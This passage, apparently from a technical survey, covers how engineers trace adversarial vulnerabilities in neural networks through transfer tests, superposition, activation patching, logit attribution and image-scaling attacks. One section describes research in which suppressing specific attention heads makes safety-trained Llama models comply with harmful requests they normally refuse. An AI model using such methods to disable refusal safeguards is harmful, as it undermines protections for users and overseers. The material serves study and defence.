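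They attribute both results to how readily an architecture learns the non-robust features that ResNet-50 uses. Nakkiran's non-transferring examples fit this explanation, since they taught a new network almost nothing about real objects. But five architectures is a small sample, and an architecture that resembles ResNet-50 in some other way might also do well on one measure and badly on the other. Even if the explanation is right, transfer depends on the architecture as well as the photos, because the architecture affects which of the photos' fragile patterns a network learns.

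Hwang, Han and colleagues (2022), in *Similarity of Neural Architectures using Adversarial Attack Transferability*, measured the architecture's influence on a larger scale, with 69 ImageNet classifiers. They chose networks with accuracies between 79% and 83%, so that differences in accuracy would not dominate the results. For two networks A and B, they took the photos that both label correctly and computed

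similarity = log[100 · (r_AB + r_BA) / 2],

where r_AB is the share of A's adversarial examples that fool B, and r_BA is the reverse. A small floor keeps the logarithm defined when nothing transfers. If 30% of A's examples fool B and 10% of B's fool A, the similarity is log 20. The highest possible value is log 100.

They then fitted a statistical model to find which of 13 design choices best predicted similarity. The basic type of network mattered most, such as whether it was convolutional or a transformer, which uses attention to relate different parts of the picture. The design of the input layer mattered about as much as other basic components. ConvNeXt-T, a convolutional network, was grouped with several transformers, and networks in that group typically had a first layer that divides the picture into 4 × 4 patches. An engineer who finds that attacks transfer only within one architecture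 may therefore still need to identify the layer responsible.

This is weaker evidence than a swap because Hwang and colleagues compared existing networks that differed in many ways at once. Input size also predicted similarity, but they resized each altered photo when two networks expected different sizes. Xie and colleagues showed that enlarging a picture by one pixel a side can stop a replayed attack, so the resizing may explain part of the link between input size and similarity.

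### Differences between seeds

Comparisons between architectures mean little unless engineers know how much two copies of one architecture differ. McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, measured this on a challenge set. They fine-tuned BERT on MultiNLI 100 times, changing only the order of the training examples and the starting weights of the classifier on top. The 100 networks had almost the same accuracy on ordinary MultiNLI examples, and two networks agreed on 93.1% of the labels on average.

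The challenge set, HANS, contains pairs that a network gets wrong if it relies on shallow rules. One such rule is that a premise entails any hypothesis made from its words. "The doctor visited the lawyer" contains every word of "The lawyer visited the doctor" but doesn't entail it. The table covers pairs for which this rule gives the wrong answer. Guessing would score 50% on them.

| Test | Lowest accuracy | Highest accuracy | Average |
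|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary MultiNLI pairs | 83.6% | 84.8% | 84% |
| All HANS pairs of this kind | 5% | 55% | 28% |
| Subject and object swapped | 0% | 66% | 19% |
| Added phrase, as in "the judge behind the manager" | 4% | 76% | 41% |
| Passive sentences | 0% | 4% | 1% |

A researcher who trained two architectures once each could see scores of 5% and 55% and attribute the difference to architecture, even though different training runs of BERT can produce both scores.

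By contrast, every network failed on the passive sentences, so the cause is probably something all 100 share, such as MultiNLI, BERT's architecture or its pre-training. All 100 networks also mislabelled the same 526 of 9,815 ordinary MultiNLI pairs. McCoy and colleagues think some of these pairs have wrong labels in the dataset. In one of them, the hypothesis attributes a fact to a report that the premise never mentions.

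The seed only partly explains the variation in scores. McCoy and colleagues suggest that many sets of weights fit the training data equally well, and that the seed determines which one a network reaches. *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) describes later research that supports this, in which the networks that did well on these pairs and the ones that failed lie in different basins, regions of low loss separated by higher loss. Developers could narrow the range of solutions a network might reach with more varied training data or an architecture that favours grammatical rules, so either component may still be at fault even when the seed has a large effect.

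### Superposition as a rival explanation

Ilyas and colleagues argue that adversarial examples transfer between networks because networks trained on similar photos learn similar fragile patterns. Another explanation is that the weakness comes from how a network stores features, whether or not those features are fragile in the photos themselves.

Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, assume that a network represents each feature as a direction in the space of its internal values. A set of M features in d dimensions is in superposition if it meets two conditions:

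1. M is greater than d, and at least two of the directions are not at right angles.
2. The network can still recover approximately how active each feature is.

If feature i has direction vᵢ and activity aᵢ, the internal values are h = Σ aᵢvᵢ. With directions of length 1, the network reads feature j as

vⱼ · h = aⱼ + Σ aᵢ(vⱼ · vᵢ),

where the sum runs over every other feature i. The sum is called interference. It usually stays small because only a few features are active in any ordinary photo, but an attacker can activate combinations that ordinary photos never contain.

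Suppose a small classifier stores three features in two dimensions, with "knife" at (1, 0), "umbrella" at (0, 1) and "shine" at (0.71, −0.71). A photo gives readings of 0.6 for "knife" and 0.3 for "umbrella". An attacker changes the pixels so that "shine" drops by 0.3. This shifts the internal values by −0.3 × (0.71, −0.71), or about (−0.21, 0.21). "Knife" falls to 0.39 and "umbrella" rises to 0.51, so the classifier reports an umbrella even though the attacker changed only the shine.

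A second classifier stores the same three features but puts "shine" at (0.71, 0.71). The same attack lowers both readings by 0.21, to 0.39 for "knife" and 0.09 for "umbrella", so the classifier still outputs "knife". An attack that exploits interference transfers only if the two networks arrange their features in similar ways. Stevinson and colleagues use a similar pair of networks to argue that the number of dimensions alone doesn't determine which attacks work.

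Large networks can store many more features, so an attacker can combine many small effects. If 100 features each overlap with "knife" by 0.05, and the attacker changes each by 0.1 in the most damaging direction, the "knife" reading changes by 100 × 0.05 × 0.1 = 0.5.

### Experiments with toy networks

*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, by Gorton and Lewis, tests the idea on small networks trained to compress 100 features into 20 internal units and then reconstruct them. The researchers controlled superposition by training 30 networks on data in which the chance that a feature was active ranged from 100% down to 10%. When features are active less often, overlap between them causes less error, so the network stores more of them. Networks with more superposition were generally more vulnerable to small attacks, except for a dip in vulnerability where features formed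 pairs pointing in opposite directions.

Gorton and Lewis also kept the data the same and added adversarial training, which reduced both vulnerability and the number of features per dimension. Average interference in an ordinary network was about twice that in a robust one. But the robust networks often resisted attack better than expected from their amount of superposition. Gorton and Lewis suspect that the arrangement of the features matters as well as their number.

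They controlled superposition by varying how many input features were active, which also changed the data. They argue that the change in data should have made networks with more superposition look less vulnerable, so it can't explain the trend. Stevinson and colleagues partly avoided this problem by also varying network width. In their task, every input number is evidence for one class, and the correct label is the class with the most evidence, so they can recompute the label after an attack. They count an attack only if the correct label stays the same and the network's answer changes.

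With as many internal dimensions as classes, the network stored the classes at right angles to each other, and 1,000 attempts produced no adversarial example. With only two dimensions, accuracy under attack fell from 98.7% for two classes to 75.8% for four, 31.0% for six and 11.1% for eight. The perturbations that PGD found were also closely aligned with the direction predicted by the theory, with cosine similarities between 0.92 and 0.97, compared with about 0 for random directions.

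Stevinson and colleagues then varied which classes tended to be active together in the data and tested whether attacks transferred between networks that differed only in their random seeds.

| Data | Transfer between seeds |
|---|---|
| Classes active independently | 5% |
| Classes active in pairs | 33% |
| All classes linked in a cycle | 98% |

Stronger links left fewer good ways to arrange the classes, so the networks arranged them similarly and had similar weaknesses. This explains how data can cause adversarial examples to transfer between models without containing any fragile pattern.

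The 5% result also shows how the table of suspects can mislead. Every copy had to compress its features into too few dimensions, so they all had the same kind of weakness, and the seed determined only which perturbation would exploit it. Because the attacks rarely worked on copies with new seeds, an engineer would blame the seed. Searching for new attacks on each copy would reveal the shared weakness, because success would stay high whatever the seed.

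### Experiments with image classifiers

Nobody can yet directly set the amount of superposition in a full-sized network, so Gorton and Lewis varied robustness and looked for a change in superposition. They used ResNet18 networks trained on ImageNet, either without adversarial training or with L2 budgets of 1, 3 or 5. For each network, they trained sparse autoencoders, which try to rebuild the network's internal values from a few active features at a time. The more robust the network, the more accurately an autoencoder rebuilt its values, which suggests that more robust networks had less superposition.

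They also counted the features the autoencoders found in ordinary photos and adversarial examples. In the last of the four stages, ordinary photos activated 126 features on average, PGD examples 351, and examples from the single-step attack 128. The PGD result fits the idea that attacks combine many interfering features.

But these experiments don't show that reducing superposition would make ResNet18 more robust. Gorton and Lewis know of no other change that could explain the better reconstruction. Even if superposition did fall, though, the drop may have been a side effect of adversarial training. If that training makes a network stop using non-robust features, as Ilyas and colleagues argue, the network has fewer features to store and needs less superposition, so the result fits both explanations.

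Stevinson and colleagues came closer to a swap by adding a narrow layer just before the output of a vision transformer and varying its width. On CIFAR-10, they used the directions of the ten classes in this layer to predict how an attack would change the scores of classes other than the original and the new one. The correlation between prediction and result was 0.89 with two dimensions and 0.16 with ten. On CIFAR-100, the correlation fell from 0.61 to 0.34 as the layer widened from 20 to 100 dimensions. Interference in this layer helps determine what successful attacks look like, especially when the layer is narrow.

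It had much less effect on whether attacks succeeded.

| Dimensions | Accuracy on unaltered photos | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 57.6% | 11.5% |
| 3 | 78.2% | 12.9% |
| 5 | 87.5% | 13.4% |
| 10 | 89.1% | 13.8% |

Assuming the attack corrected none of the original mistakes, it changed the answer on about 80% of correctly labelled photos when the narrow layer had two dimensions and about 85% when it had ten. Stevinson and colleagues argue from these results that the vulnerability isn't simply due to reduced capacity. But the results also suggest that the narrow layer wasn't the main source, since widening it left the network about as easy to fool. Superposition in earlier layers could still be responsible. They claim only that superposition is enough to cause vulnerability, and accept that it may not be necessary.

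### Separating the two explanations

Fragile patterns and superposition could each explain transfer, so observing transfer doesn't show which is the source. Networks trained on similar photos should learn similar fragile patterns. They should also arrange their features similarly, so those features should interfere in similar ways. The relabelling experiment doesn't settle the matter either. Gorton and Lewis argue that a perturbation that exploits interference still contains combinations of useful features, from which a new network could learn.

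Each mechanism can cause adversarial examples without the other. The optimal Gaussian classifier of Ilyas and colleagues has a separate weight for each measurement, so features don't have to share space, yet a small change to one measurement flips its classification. In the toy task of Stevinson and colleagues, a network with enough dimensions had no adversarial examples, so the data alone could not have caused the weakness of the compressed networks. It is still unknown how much each mechanism contributes in a real classifier, and finding out would require two swaps with re-optimised attacks.

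| Swap | If superposition is the main source | If non-robust features are the main source |
|---|---|---|
| Same photos, less interference in the network | Attack success falls | Attack success stays high |
| Photos without non-robust features, same interference | Attack success stays high | Attack success falls |

Researchers would also have to make both changes together, because either mechanism alone might let an attack through, as in Case B. Neither change is possible yet in a full-sized network. The robustified photos still contain non-robust features, and a wider network might store more features and have as much interference as before. Artificial images are the most practical place to start, because researchers decide which patterns exist in them and can measure the interference exactly.

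Such images would also allow a more informative transfer test. Researchers could train one network with heavy interference and another with none on the same images, then test attacks built against the first network on the second. An attack that reverses a pattern in the images should fool both networks if both use that pattern, while an attack that depends on interference should fool only the first.

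### Attack method, budget and shared pre-training

*The Relationship Between Network Similarity and Transferability of Adversarial Attacks* (2025) notes that researchers still need consistent and fair ways to compare transfer rates between experiments. The choice of attack alone can change the diagnosis, as Nakkiran's non-transferring examples show. He and colleagues also raised transfer on purpose by mixing the shared and noise directions in a ratio of 1.5 to 1. The new perturbation fooled the attacked network about as often as the original (69.4% versus 69.8%) but fooled fresh copies more often (62.8% versus 51.0%).

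Comparing many pairs of networks under one attack is more reliable than interpreting a single transfer rate. Hwang and colleagues found that similarities between networks measured with PGD correlated strongly with those measured with other attacks, including AutoAttack and several designed to transfer well. If the engineers at the photo service found that attacks transfer better between copies of one architecture than between different architectures, they could therefore be more confident in that pattern than in any particular percentage.

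Transfer also depends on the budget. When He and colleagues doubled theirs, the share of photos on which the original perturbation fooled fresh networks rose from 46.7% to 73.6%, and the share for the noise part rose from 20.3% to 40.0%. Changing the number of attack steps from 5 to 100 made much less difference. An engineer who treated 30% as the cut-off for transfer would attribute the noise part to the seed at the smaller budget and to a shared source at the larger one. Measuring transfer at several budgets avoids relying on one cut-off.

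Pre-training can give two models a common source of vulnerability that engineers overlook. McCoy and colleagues started all 100 of their networks from the same pre-trained BERT, and they suspect that repeating the pre-training would have made the results vary even more. Chang and colleagues' results on jailbreaks support this.

Pre-training can also make networks less alike in some ways. Stevinson and colleagues found that vision transformers trained only on CIFAR-10 arranged the ten classes similarly from one seed to the next, probably because the same pairs of classes were hard for all of them to separate. They then fine-tuned a network pre-trained on 14 million other images. It labelled CIFAR-10 photos almost perfectly, but the arrangement of the classes now varied with the seed. The researchers didn't measure whether this made attacks transfer less, and the fine-tuned networks could still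 share weaknesses in their earlier layers.

Suppose the photo service's classifier and all three comparison classifiers started from the same public network. If the altered knife photo fools all four, the engineers can't tell whether the cause is the company's photos or the public network's earlier training. They would need to repeat the test with classifiers that start from random weights, or from a network that someone else pre-trained on different images. If the perturbation then stops transferring even between classifiers trained on the company's photos, the public network is the most likely cause.

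## Locating the failing part inside a network

The engineers at the photo service might learn from transfer tests that the weakness came with the public network, but not which part of that network causes it to mislabel a picture of a knife. They can read every number the classifier computes for the original and altered photos. Many of these numbers will differ, but most of the differences may not affect the label.

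Researchers use two main techniques to narrow down which part of a network is failing. Activation patching changes values inside the network and measures the effect on the output. Logit attribution divides the output into contributions from the network's parts without changing any values.

### Activation patching

Activation patching needs two inputs and three runs of the network. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, explain it with the prompts "The Eiffel Tower is in" and "The Colosseum is in":

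1. Run the model on the Eiffel Tower prompt, which it completes with "Paris", and store the values that each part computes.
2. Run it on the Colosseum prompt and record its scores for "Paris" and "Rome".
3. Run it on the Colosseum prompt again, but replace the values of one part with those stored in step 1.

If the model now answers "Paris", the replaced part matters for the answer. Researchers repeat step 3 for every part and compare the effects. They often measure these in logits, the raw scores that a network computes before converting them into probabilities. Let LD be the logit of "Paris" minus the logit of "Rome". The effect of patching a part is

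(LD after patching − LD on the Colosseum prompt) / (LD on the Eiffel Tower prompt − LD on the Colosseum prompt).

If LD is 4 on the Eiffel Tower prompt, −4 on the Colosseum prompt and 2 after patching, the effect is 6/8 = 0.75. An effect of 1 means the patch fully restored the original preference for "Paris".

The engineers can test one part of the network by copying its values between the runs on the original knife photo and the adversarial version. If copying the original's values into the adversarial run raises the "knife" score from 0.31 to 0.85, this attack depended on the change in that part. If copying the adversarial values into the original run lowers the score from 0.93 to 0.35, the change in that part is enough to let the photo through. Both tests reuse one attack, so they don't show whether a new search could find a way past the network after the engineers protect that part.

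A patch is informative only if the part is small and patching other parts of the same size has much less effect. In a network where each layer takes input only from the layer before it, restoring all the values in any one layer always restores the original answer, so the result doesn't show which layer failed. Even a small part with an unusually large effect may only be passing on an error. If layer 3 encodes the blade incorrectly and a properly working unit in layer 9 passes on that error, patching the unit can still correct the answer.

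### Logit attribution

Logit attribution relies on the structure of the transformer, the type of network behind most language models. Each layer contains attention heads, which move information between positions in the text, and an MLP, a small network that processes each position separately. Every head and MLP adds its output to a running total, and the model computes its logits from the final total. If the rescaling just before this last step stays fixed, the logit of a possible next word k is a sum,

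logit of k = Σ Wₖ · hᵢ,

where hᵢ is the output of part i and Wₖ is the list of weights the model uses to score k. Each term is the attribution of one part.

*The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) shows that such a term approximates the part's direct effect, which is how much the logit would change if the part's output were removed while all other parts kept their original outputs. In a running network, later parts respond to the change. Ablation replaces a part's output and lets the rest of the network respond, so it measures the total effect.

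The two can differ completely. Suppose a model's answer depends on the margin between the right letter and a wrong one, and three parts contribute to that margin.

| Run | Early part | Head | Late part | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | +2 | −5 | +1 | −2 |
| Head removed, late part held fixed | +2 | 0 | +1 | +3 |
| Head removed, late part responds | +2 | 0 | −4 | −2 |

Removing the head may not correct the answer, although its attribution of −5 suggests that it would. If the late part responds as in the last row, the model makes the same mistake without the head.

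### Acronyms in GPT-2 Small

García-Carrasco, Maté and Trujillo (2024), in *Detecting and Understanding Vulnerabilities in Language Models via Mechanistic Interpretability*, combined both techniques with an adversarial search. They studied GPT-2 Small, a 2019 language model with 144 attention heads in 12 layers. Its task was to supply the third letter of an acronym, such as the "O" after "The Chief Executive Officer (CE".

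1. They patched each head on ordinary three-word phrases, replacing its output with the output from a phrase with a different third word. The measure was the logit of the right letter minus the highest logit among the other capitals. Heads 8.11, 9.9 and 10.10 had the largest effects. The first number gives the layer and the second the head, both counted from 0. Further experiments suggested that these heads attend to the third word and copy its capital letter.
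2. They searched for third words that caused errors. The search adjusted the list of numbers that represents the word, using gradients computed at the nearest real noun. They repeated it until they had 1,000 phrases that the model got wrong.
3. They compared how often each letter began the third word in these phrases and in the original ones. A and S were about 6 and 3 times more likely to appear in the adversarial set.
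4. They applied logit attribution to the adversarial phrases whose third word began with A. All three heads pushed against the right letter, and head 10.10 pushed much harder than the other two. When they calculated its contribution to each capital letter separately, it consistently favoured Q. The phrases with S gave similar results.

García-Carrasco and colleagues conclude that head 10.10 is the most important source of the vulnerability.

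### Testing the conclusion about head 10.10

The search may reach nouns beginning with A and S more easily than other nouns, just as PGD converged on stripes more often than dots in the knife photos. The letter counts therefore don't show that the model is unusually bad at those two letters.

In this case the researchers could have avoided the problem by putting every candidate noun into the same phrases and counting the errors for each letter, since the search changed only one word and chose it from a fixed list. Replacing a noun is also a large change that usually alters the right answer, so the adversarial phrases lack the nearly identical original that serves as a control for a small perturbation.

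The choice of heads may also have missed a cause of the failure. Heads 8.11, 9.9 and 10.10 matter on ordinary phrases, but a head that does little on those could still cause errors on unusual ones. García-Carrasco and colleagues calculated attributions for every head on the adversarial phrases but interpreted only the three they had already found, and they did not rank the MLPs. Patching each head and MLP on the adversarial phrases would show whether the failure depends on the same parts as normal behaviour.

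The last step of the argument rests on attribution alone. Head 10.10 is in the eleventh of twelve layers, so many earlier parts have already processed its input. If one of those parts represents an A noun in a way that resembles a Q noun, a head that copies letters correctly will favour Q. Attribution would then attribute the error to the head, although it arose earlier. A large contribution from head 10.10 is also unsurprising, since patching had already identified it as one of the model's main letter-copying heads.

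García-Carrasco and colleagues did not try to repair head 10.10 and left methods of reducing the vulnerability to future work. To test whether the head's output matters to the failure, researchers could replace its output on an adversarial phrase with its output on a phrase that the model correctly completes with A. If this worked much better than patching other heads, it would show that the output matters. But a head that copies letters might supply the missing A even if the mistake began earlier in the network, so researchers would also have to patch the components that feed into it.

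The preference for Q is still a useful lead because it predicts a specific mistake. Researchers can check whether the model confuses A with Q on ordinary phrases, and whether it does so less often when they weaken head 10.10.

### Three channels in an image classifier

Coppola and Lee (2024), in *Investigating and Unmasking Feature-Level Vulnerabilities of CNNs to Adversarial Perturbations*, intervened directly with adversarial values. They used ResNet-20, an image classifier trained on CIFAR-10, whose first layer has 16 channels, one per filter. They attacked test photos that the network had labelled correctly, using Auto-PGD, a version of PGD that adjusts its own step size, at the usual L∞ budget of 8/255.

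For each photo, Coppola and Lee took the first layer's values from the unaltered version and replaced some channels with those from the adversarial version. The rest of the network then processed the mixture. They tried all 560 ways to choose three of the 16 channels. The most damaging choice lowered accuracy by 98%, while most of the others had only a small effect.

Replacing any single channel lowered accuracy by at most 19 percentage points. The separate effects of the three channels in the worst set add up to at most 57 points, so at least 41 points of the drop came from replacing them together.

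The comparison with the other sets shows that not every set of three altered channels breaks the network, but it doesn't explain what is special about the worst three. Coppola and Lee found that channels whose filters had larger weights tended to be more vulnerable, which they think makes sense because larger weights also enlarge the perturbation. Adding random noise of the same size to the same channels would help distinguish a weakness to adversarial patterns from a general dependence on those channels.

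The experiment shows that altering three channels is enough to cause the errors, but the attack might still succeed if the engineers restored those three and left the other 13 altered. Every perturbation also passes through the first layer, so the original fault could be in later layers that are too sensitive to these channels' outputs.

The result also depends on the attack. When Coppola and Lee repeated the experiment with the Carlini–Wagner attack and with HopSkipJump, which uses only the network's outputs, they had to replace nearly all the channels to cause comparable damage. One likely reason, at least for Carlini–Wagner, is that its changes are barely large enough to work, so even a slightly incomplete perturbation may fail. But the ranking of channel sets by their effect on the logits was very similar across the three attacks.

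Other networks showed less extreme concentration. On Imagenette, a set of larger photos, changing some sets of four of the 32 channels lowered accuracy by more than half. In a small network that told handwritten 3s from 7s, serious errors appeared only when almost half of the 16 channels changed. Coppola and Lee didn't test a defence, and they examined only one trained network for each dataset, so they can't say how much the concentration varies with the random seed.

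### Safety-trained language models

Researchers have applied the same approach to jailbreaks by looking for the parts of a language model that make it refuse harmful requests. In *SoK*, Zhao, Li and Sun (2025) present a framework for intervening on words in the prompt, neurons, layers and directions in the model's internal values. They compare how often three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters refuse before and after each intervention.

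Zhao and colleagues report that the parts that most affect refusal are concentrated in the early-to-middle layers and in about 1–2% of the neurons. Switching off these neurons changed the models' behaviour much less often than removing layers did. They take this as a sign of redundancy, meaning that several groups of neurons contribute to the same decision.

Their scoring rule could also explain the result. They tried removing many runs of consecutive layers and counted a prompt if any removal changed the model's decision, but they switched off all the selected neurons in a single intervention. Layer removal therefore had many more chances to change the decision. A fairer comparison would allow the same number of tries for neurons and include randomly chosen sets of neurons and layers of the same size.

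In *Robust Harmful Features Under Jailbreak Attacks*, Yin, Han and Li (2026) study attention heads in two Llama models. They measure how much each head contributes to a direction in the model's internal values that distinguishes refused requests from ordinary ones. They compare ordinary requests, refused harmful requests, and versions of those harmful requests that successfully jailbreak the model.

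Some attention heads contribute much less to the refusal signal during a successful jailbreak than they do when the harmful request is made directly, while others contribute more. To test whether the weakened heads matter, Yin and colleagues suppressed them on harmful requests that the models normally refused. Both models then complied with most of the requests, but they rarely did so when the same number of randomly chosen heads were suppressed instead.

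This control makes the evidence stronger than a comparison of activations alone. Yin and colleagues claim only that suppressing these heads is enough to stop a refusal, and they accept that real attacks may work in other ways. Restoring the heads' normal activity during a real jailbreak would test whether the attack depends on suppressing them.

They also suppressed the heads whose contribution had increased. This reduced the average strength of the refusal signal in later layers by 14% in one model and 18% in the other, so most of the signal must have other sources. The results also cover a narrow set of attacks. Out of about 10,000 attack samples, only 176 for one model and 378 for the other were usable, because the model had to refuse the original request and comply with the altered one.

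Yin and colleagues used the refusal signal that survives a jailbreak to build a detector that needs no additional training. With Llama-3-8B, it scored an average of 0.888 out of 1 over ten datasets, compared with 0.880 for WildGuard, a model trained to detect harmful content. With Llama-2-7B, it scored only 0.752. The detector uses signals from a wider set of parts than the two groups of heads, so its success doesn't confirm that those groups are the right ones.

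### Compensation after ablation

A part of a network may be important even if ablating it changes little. McGrath and colleagues ablated the layers of a 7-billion-parameter language model one at a time while it completed 1,209 factual statements, such as which sport a person played. To ablate a layer, they replaced its output with its output on other prompts. They then measured how each later layer's direct contribution to the model's preferred answer changed.

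In one example, McGrath and colleagues ablated the attention heads in layer 18, and the heads in layer 20 then contributed more. They call this the Hydra effect, after the monster that grows new heads. Several late MLPs, which normally lower the leading answer's logit, also compensated by lowering it less. In the middle layers, where compensation was strongest, the two responses together restored about 70% of the lost logit. Removing a layer that directly contributed 10 points to a logit would therefore lower the logit by only about 3.

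Layer 18 contributes to the answer in the intact model, but layer 20 partly takes over when layer 18 is removed. Similarly, if Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle and Suzy's breaks it, Billy's would have broken it had hers missed. McGrath and colleagues ask which of the two layers should count as responsible, and suggest using Halpern's work on actual causation to answer. Before the engineers rule out a part as the source of the failure, they should therefore also ablate it together with the parts that compensate for its removal.

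Dropout can't be the whole explanation for such backup behaviour, because this model was trained without it. Researchers had suspected dropout, which randomly switches off units during training and so could teach a network to cope without them. McGrath and colleagues studied factual recall in one model and intervened on whole layers, so their results don't show whether a network would similarly restore a wrong answer caused by an attack. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (2026) also studies how layers respond to each other.

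### Patching choices that change the result

The results of activation patching also depend on details that researchers often choose by convention. Zhang and Nanda compared two ways of making the second input, replacing a word with a similar one, as in the Eiffel Tower example, and adding random noise to the numbers that represent the word. On factual prompts in GPT-2 XL, the noise method produced a peak in the measured effect of the MLPs around layer 16, which suggested that they were especially important. With word replacement, the peak hardly stood out, and the noise method's peak was two to five times as high.

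The researchers found a possible reason in GPT-2 Small, using sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the office, John gave a book to", where the right answer is "Mary". Certain attention heads copy the name they attend to. On ordinary sentences, these heads put an average of 0.58 of their attention on the right name. When the researchers added noise to the second "John", the heads put 0.26 on Mary and 0.21 on John. The noise had apparently disrupted the mechanism as well as removing information. It also made one early head appear to harm the answer, although previous research had found that this head helps.

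Measuring a patch's effect by the probability of the original answer can hide a harmful head. Changing the second "John" to "Mary" reduced that probability to only 0.03, so no patch could lower it by more than 0.03. Zhang and Nanda flagged a head as harmful if patching it lowered the probability by at least 0.027. Patching head 11.10, which other evidence shows to be harmful, lowered it by 0.022, so they missed it. They found it when they used the difference between logits, which has no such floor. Probability is therefore a particularly poor measure for finding the cause of an error, which requires detecting heads that push towards wrong answers.

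The results also depend on which words are changed. Patching after a change to the second "John" missed most of the three heads that write the answer, while changing the first "John" and "Mary" revealed all three with almost every method. In one set of tests with noise, patching several neighbouring layers at once had a highest effect 1.4 to 1.75 times the sum of the effects from patching the same layers separately, which suggests that the layers work together.

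Zhang and Nanda recommend replacing words and measuring logit differences where possible. García-Carrasco and colleagues did both when they identified the three acronym heads, so that step is better supported than the attribution that followed. Adversarial examples remove the need to choose a type of noise, but they can produce internal values that the network never encounters on ordinary inputs. The engineers at the photo service should therefore repeat the patching with several original inputs and several attacks, and trust a part more if it stands out each time.

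### Whether localisation helps with repair

Researchers often support a claim about which part of a network is responsible for a behaviour by editing that part and showing that the behaviour changes. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, argue that this can be misleading, and report that editing can work better in places other than those localisation suggests. A successful edit doesn't show that the chosen place was necessary or the best one to edit, or that edits work better where the localisation evidence is stronger.

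SHARPEN's repair of a backdoor showed that engineers can correct an error by editing a different part from the one where it began. A test of localisation therefore needs edits elsewhere as a control. Suppose a small change to head 10.10 corrects 70% of the adversarial acronyms. If comparable changes to other heads correct 68% on average, the repair is almost no evidence that head 10.10 was special. If they correct only 5%, the evidence is much stronger.

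*Decomposing and Editing Predictions by Modeling Model Computation* (Shah, Ilyas and Mądry, 2024) connects localisation to editing more directly. Its method, COAR, estimates how a particular prediction would change if researchers intervened on each component. These estimates serve a similar purpose to datamodels, but for parts of the network instead of training examples. Unlike logit attribution, they predict the result of an intervention, so researchers can check them by performing it.

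Shah and colleagues also tested their estimates in five experiments that edited models' behaviour without additional training. Their results are compatible with those of Hase and colleagues, because activation patching finds parts whose stored values can restore an answer, and these may not be the best parts to remove or adjust to repair the model. COAR estimates the effect of changing components, so it is better suited to choosing an edit.

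An edit can still have side effects, especially if one part carries several features because of superposition. If the engineers use such estimates on the knife classifier, they should record the predicted change in the "knife" score before each edit and make equally large edits to other parts for comparison. They then need to check the edited network's accuracy on ordinary photos and search for new adversarial examples against it.

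## Preprocessing, tokenisers and later stages of the pipeline

If the knife disappears from the picture before the classifier receives it, there is no point in searching the classifier for a fault. The engineers at the photo service can check for this by saving the resized copy of the altered upload. If the copy shows a banana, the classifier's answer of "banana" is correct and the error occurred in the resizer. If it still shows a knife, the first visible error occurred in the classifier, although the resizer may have made the attack easier.

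### Image-scaling attacks

Nearest-neighbour scaling, the simplest way to shrink a picture, copies one pixel from each block and ignores the rest. In the invented example below, it shrinks a picture of 6 × 6 pixels to 2 × 2 by copying the middle pixel of each 3 × 3 block. The picture is light grey except for two dark pixels.

| | Col. 1 | Col. 2 | Col. 3 | Col. 4 | Col. 5 | Col. 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
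| Row 1 | 200 | 200 | 200 | 200 | 200 | 200 |
| Row 2 | 200 | 20 | 200 | 200 | 200 | 200 |
| Row 3 | 200 | 200 | 200 | 200 | 200 | 200 |
| Row 4 | 200 | 200 | 200 | 200 | 200 | 200 |
| Row 5 | 200 | 200 | 200 | 200 | 20 | 200 |
| Row 6 | 200 | 200 | 200 | 200 | 200 | 200 |

The small picture is dark (20) at the top left and bottom right and light (200) in the other two corners. The attacker produced this dark diagonal by changing 2 of 36 pixels, which left the upload nearly plain. A resizer that averaged each block would output (8 × 200 + 20)/9 = 180 at the top left and bottom right, only slightly darker than the 200 in the other corners. To get 20 from that resizer, the attacker would have to darken all nine pixels of a block to an average of 20, and anyone looking at the upload would see the dark block.

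Xiao, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *Seeing is Not Believing*, used this weakness to hide one photo inside another. Given a source photo S and a smaller target photo T, they look for the change Δ that minimises

‖Δ‖₂ subject to ‖scale(S + Δ) − T‖∞ ≤ τ,

where τ is a small tolerance, about 2.5 on the 0–255 scale in their tests. Common scaling methods only compute weighted sums of pixels, so the attacker can solve this without knowing anything about the classifier. In one example, a picture of a sheep became a picture of a wolf when a standard program shrank it.

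Xiao and colleagues also attacked the image-recognition services of Microsoft Azure, Baidu, Aliyun and Tencent, which don't disclose how they resize pictures. To find out, they made probe images that each contained a hidden zebra, dog, rat and cat. Each animal appeared only under one combination of scaling method and output size, so the animal a service reported showed which combination it used. They needed 150 probe images to cover 600 combinations. The probe isolates the resizer well, because any classifier that recognises the four animals gives the same information.

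Once the researchers knew the settings, they hid a sheep in each of 935 photos of other things. The services of Baidu, Aliyun and Tencent gave "sheep" or "goat" as the most likely label for every photo. Azure's service tagged more than 60% of the photos "sheep" with a confidence above 0.9.

### Swapping the scaling method

Quiring, Klein and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Preprocessing*, worked out which property of a resizer allows the attack. Let β be the scaling ratio, such as 3 when a picture shrinks to a third of its width, and let σ be the kernel width, the number of neighbouring pixels in each direction that the resizer combines into one. If both are the same horizontally and vertically, the share of pixels that affect the result is at most

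(σ/β)².

In the 6 × 6 example, σ is 1 and β is 3, so the share is 1/9, or 4 of 36 pixels. An attacker can lower the share by uploading a larger photo.

In the versions examined, the programming libraries OpenCV and TensorFlow fixed the kernel width σ at 1 for nearest-neighbour scaling, 2 for bilinear and 4 for bicubic, whatever the scaling ratio. Pillow widened the kernel as the ratio grew, except in nearest-neighbour scaling. All three libraries also offered area scaling, which averages every pixel in the block.

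Quiring and colleagues re-optimised the attack for each scaling method and checked whether VGG19, an image classifier, gave the scaled picture the label of the hidden photo. By this measure alone, a better scaling method gave almost no protection. The attack still succeeded 87% of the time against Pillow's bilinear scaling and every time against area scaling.

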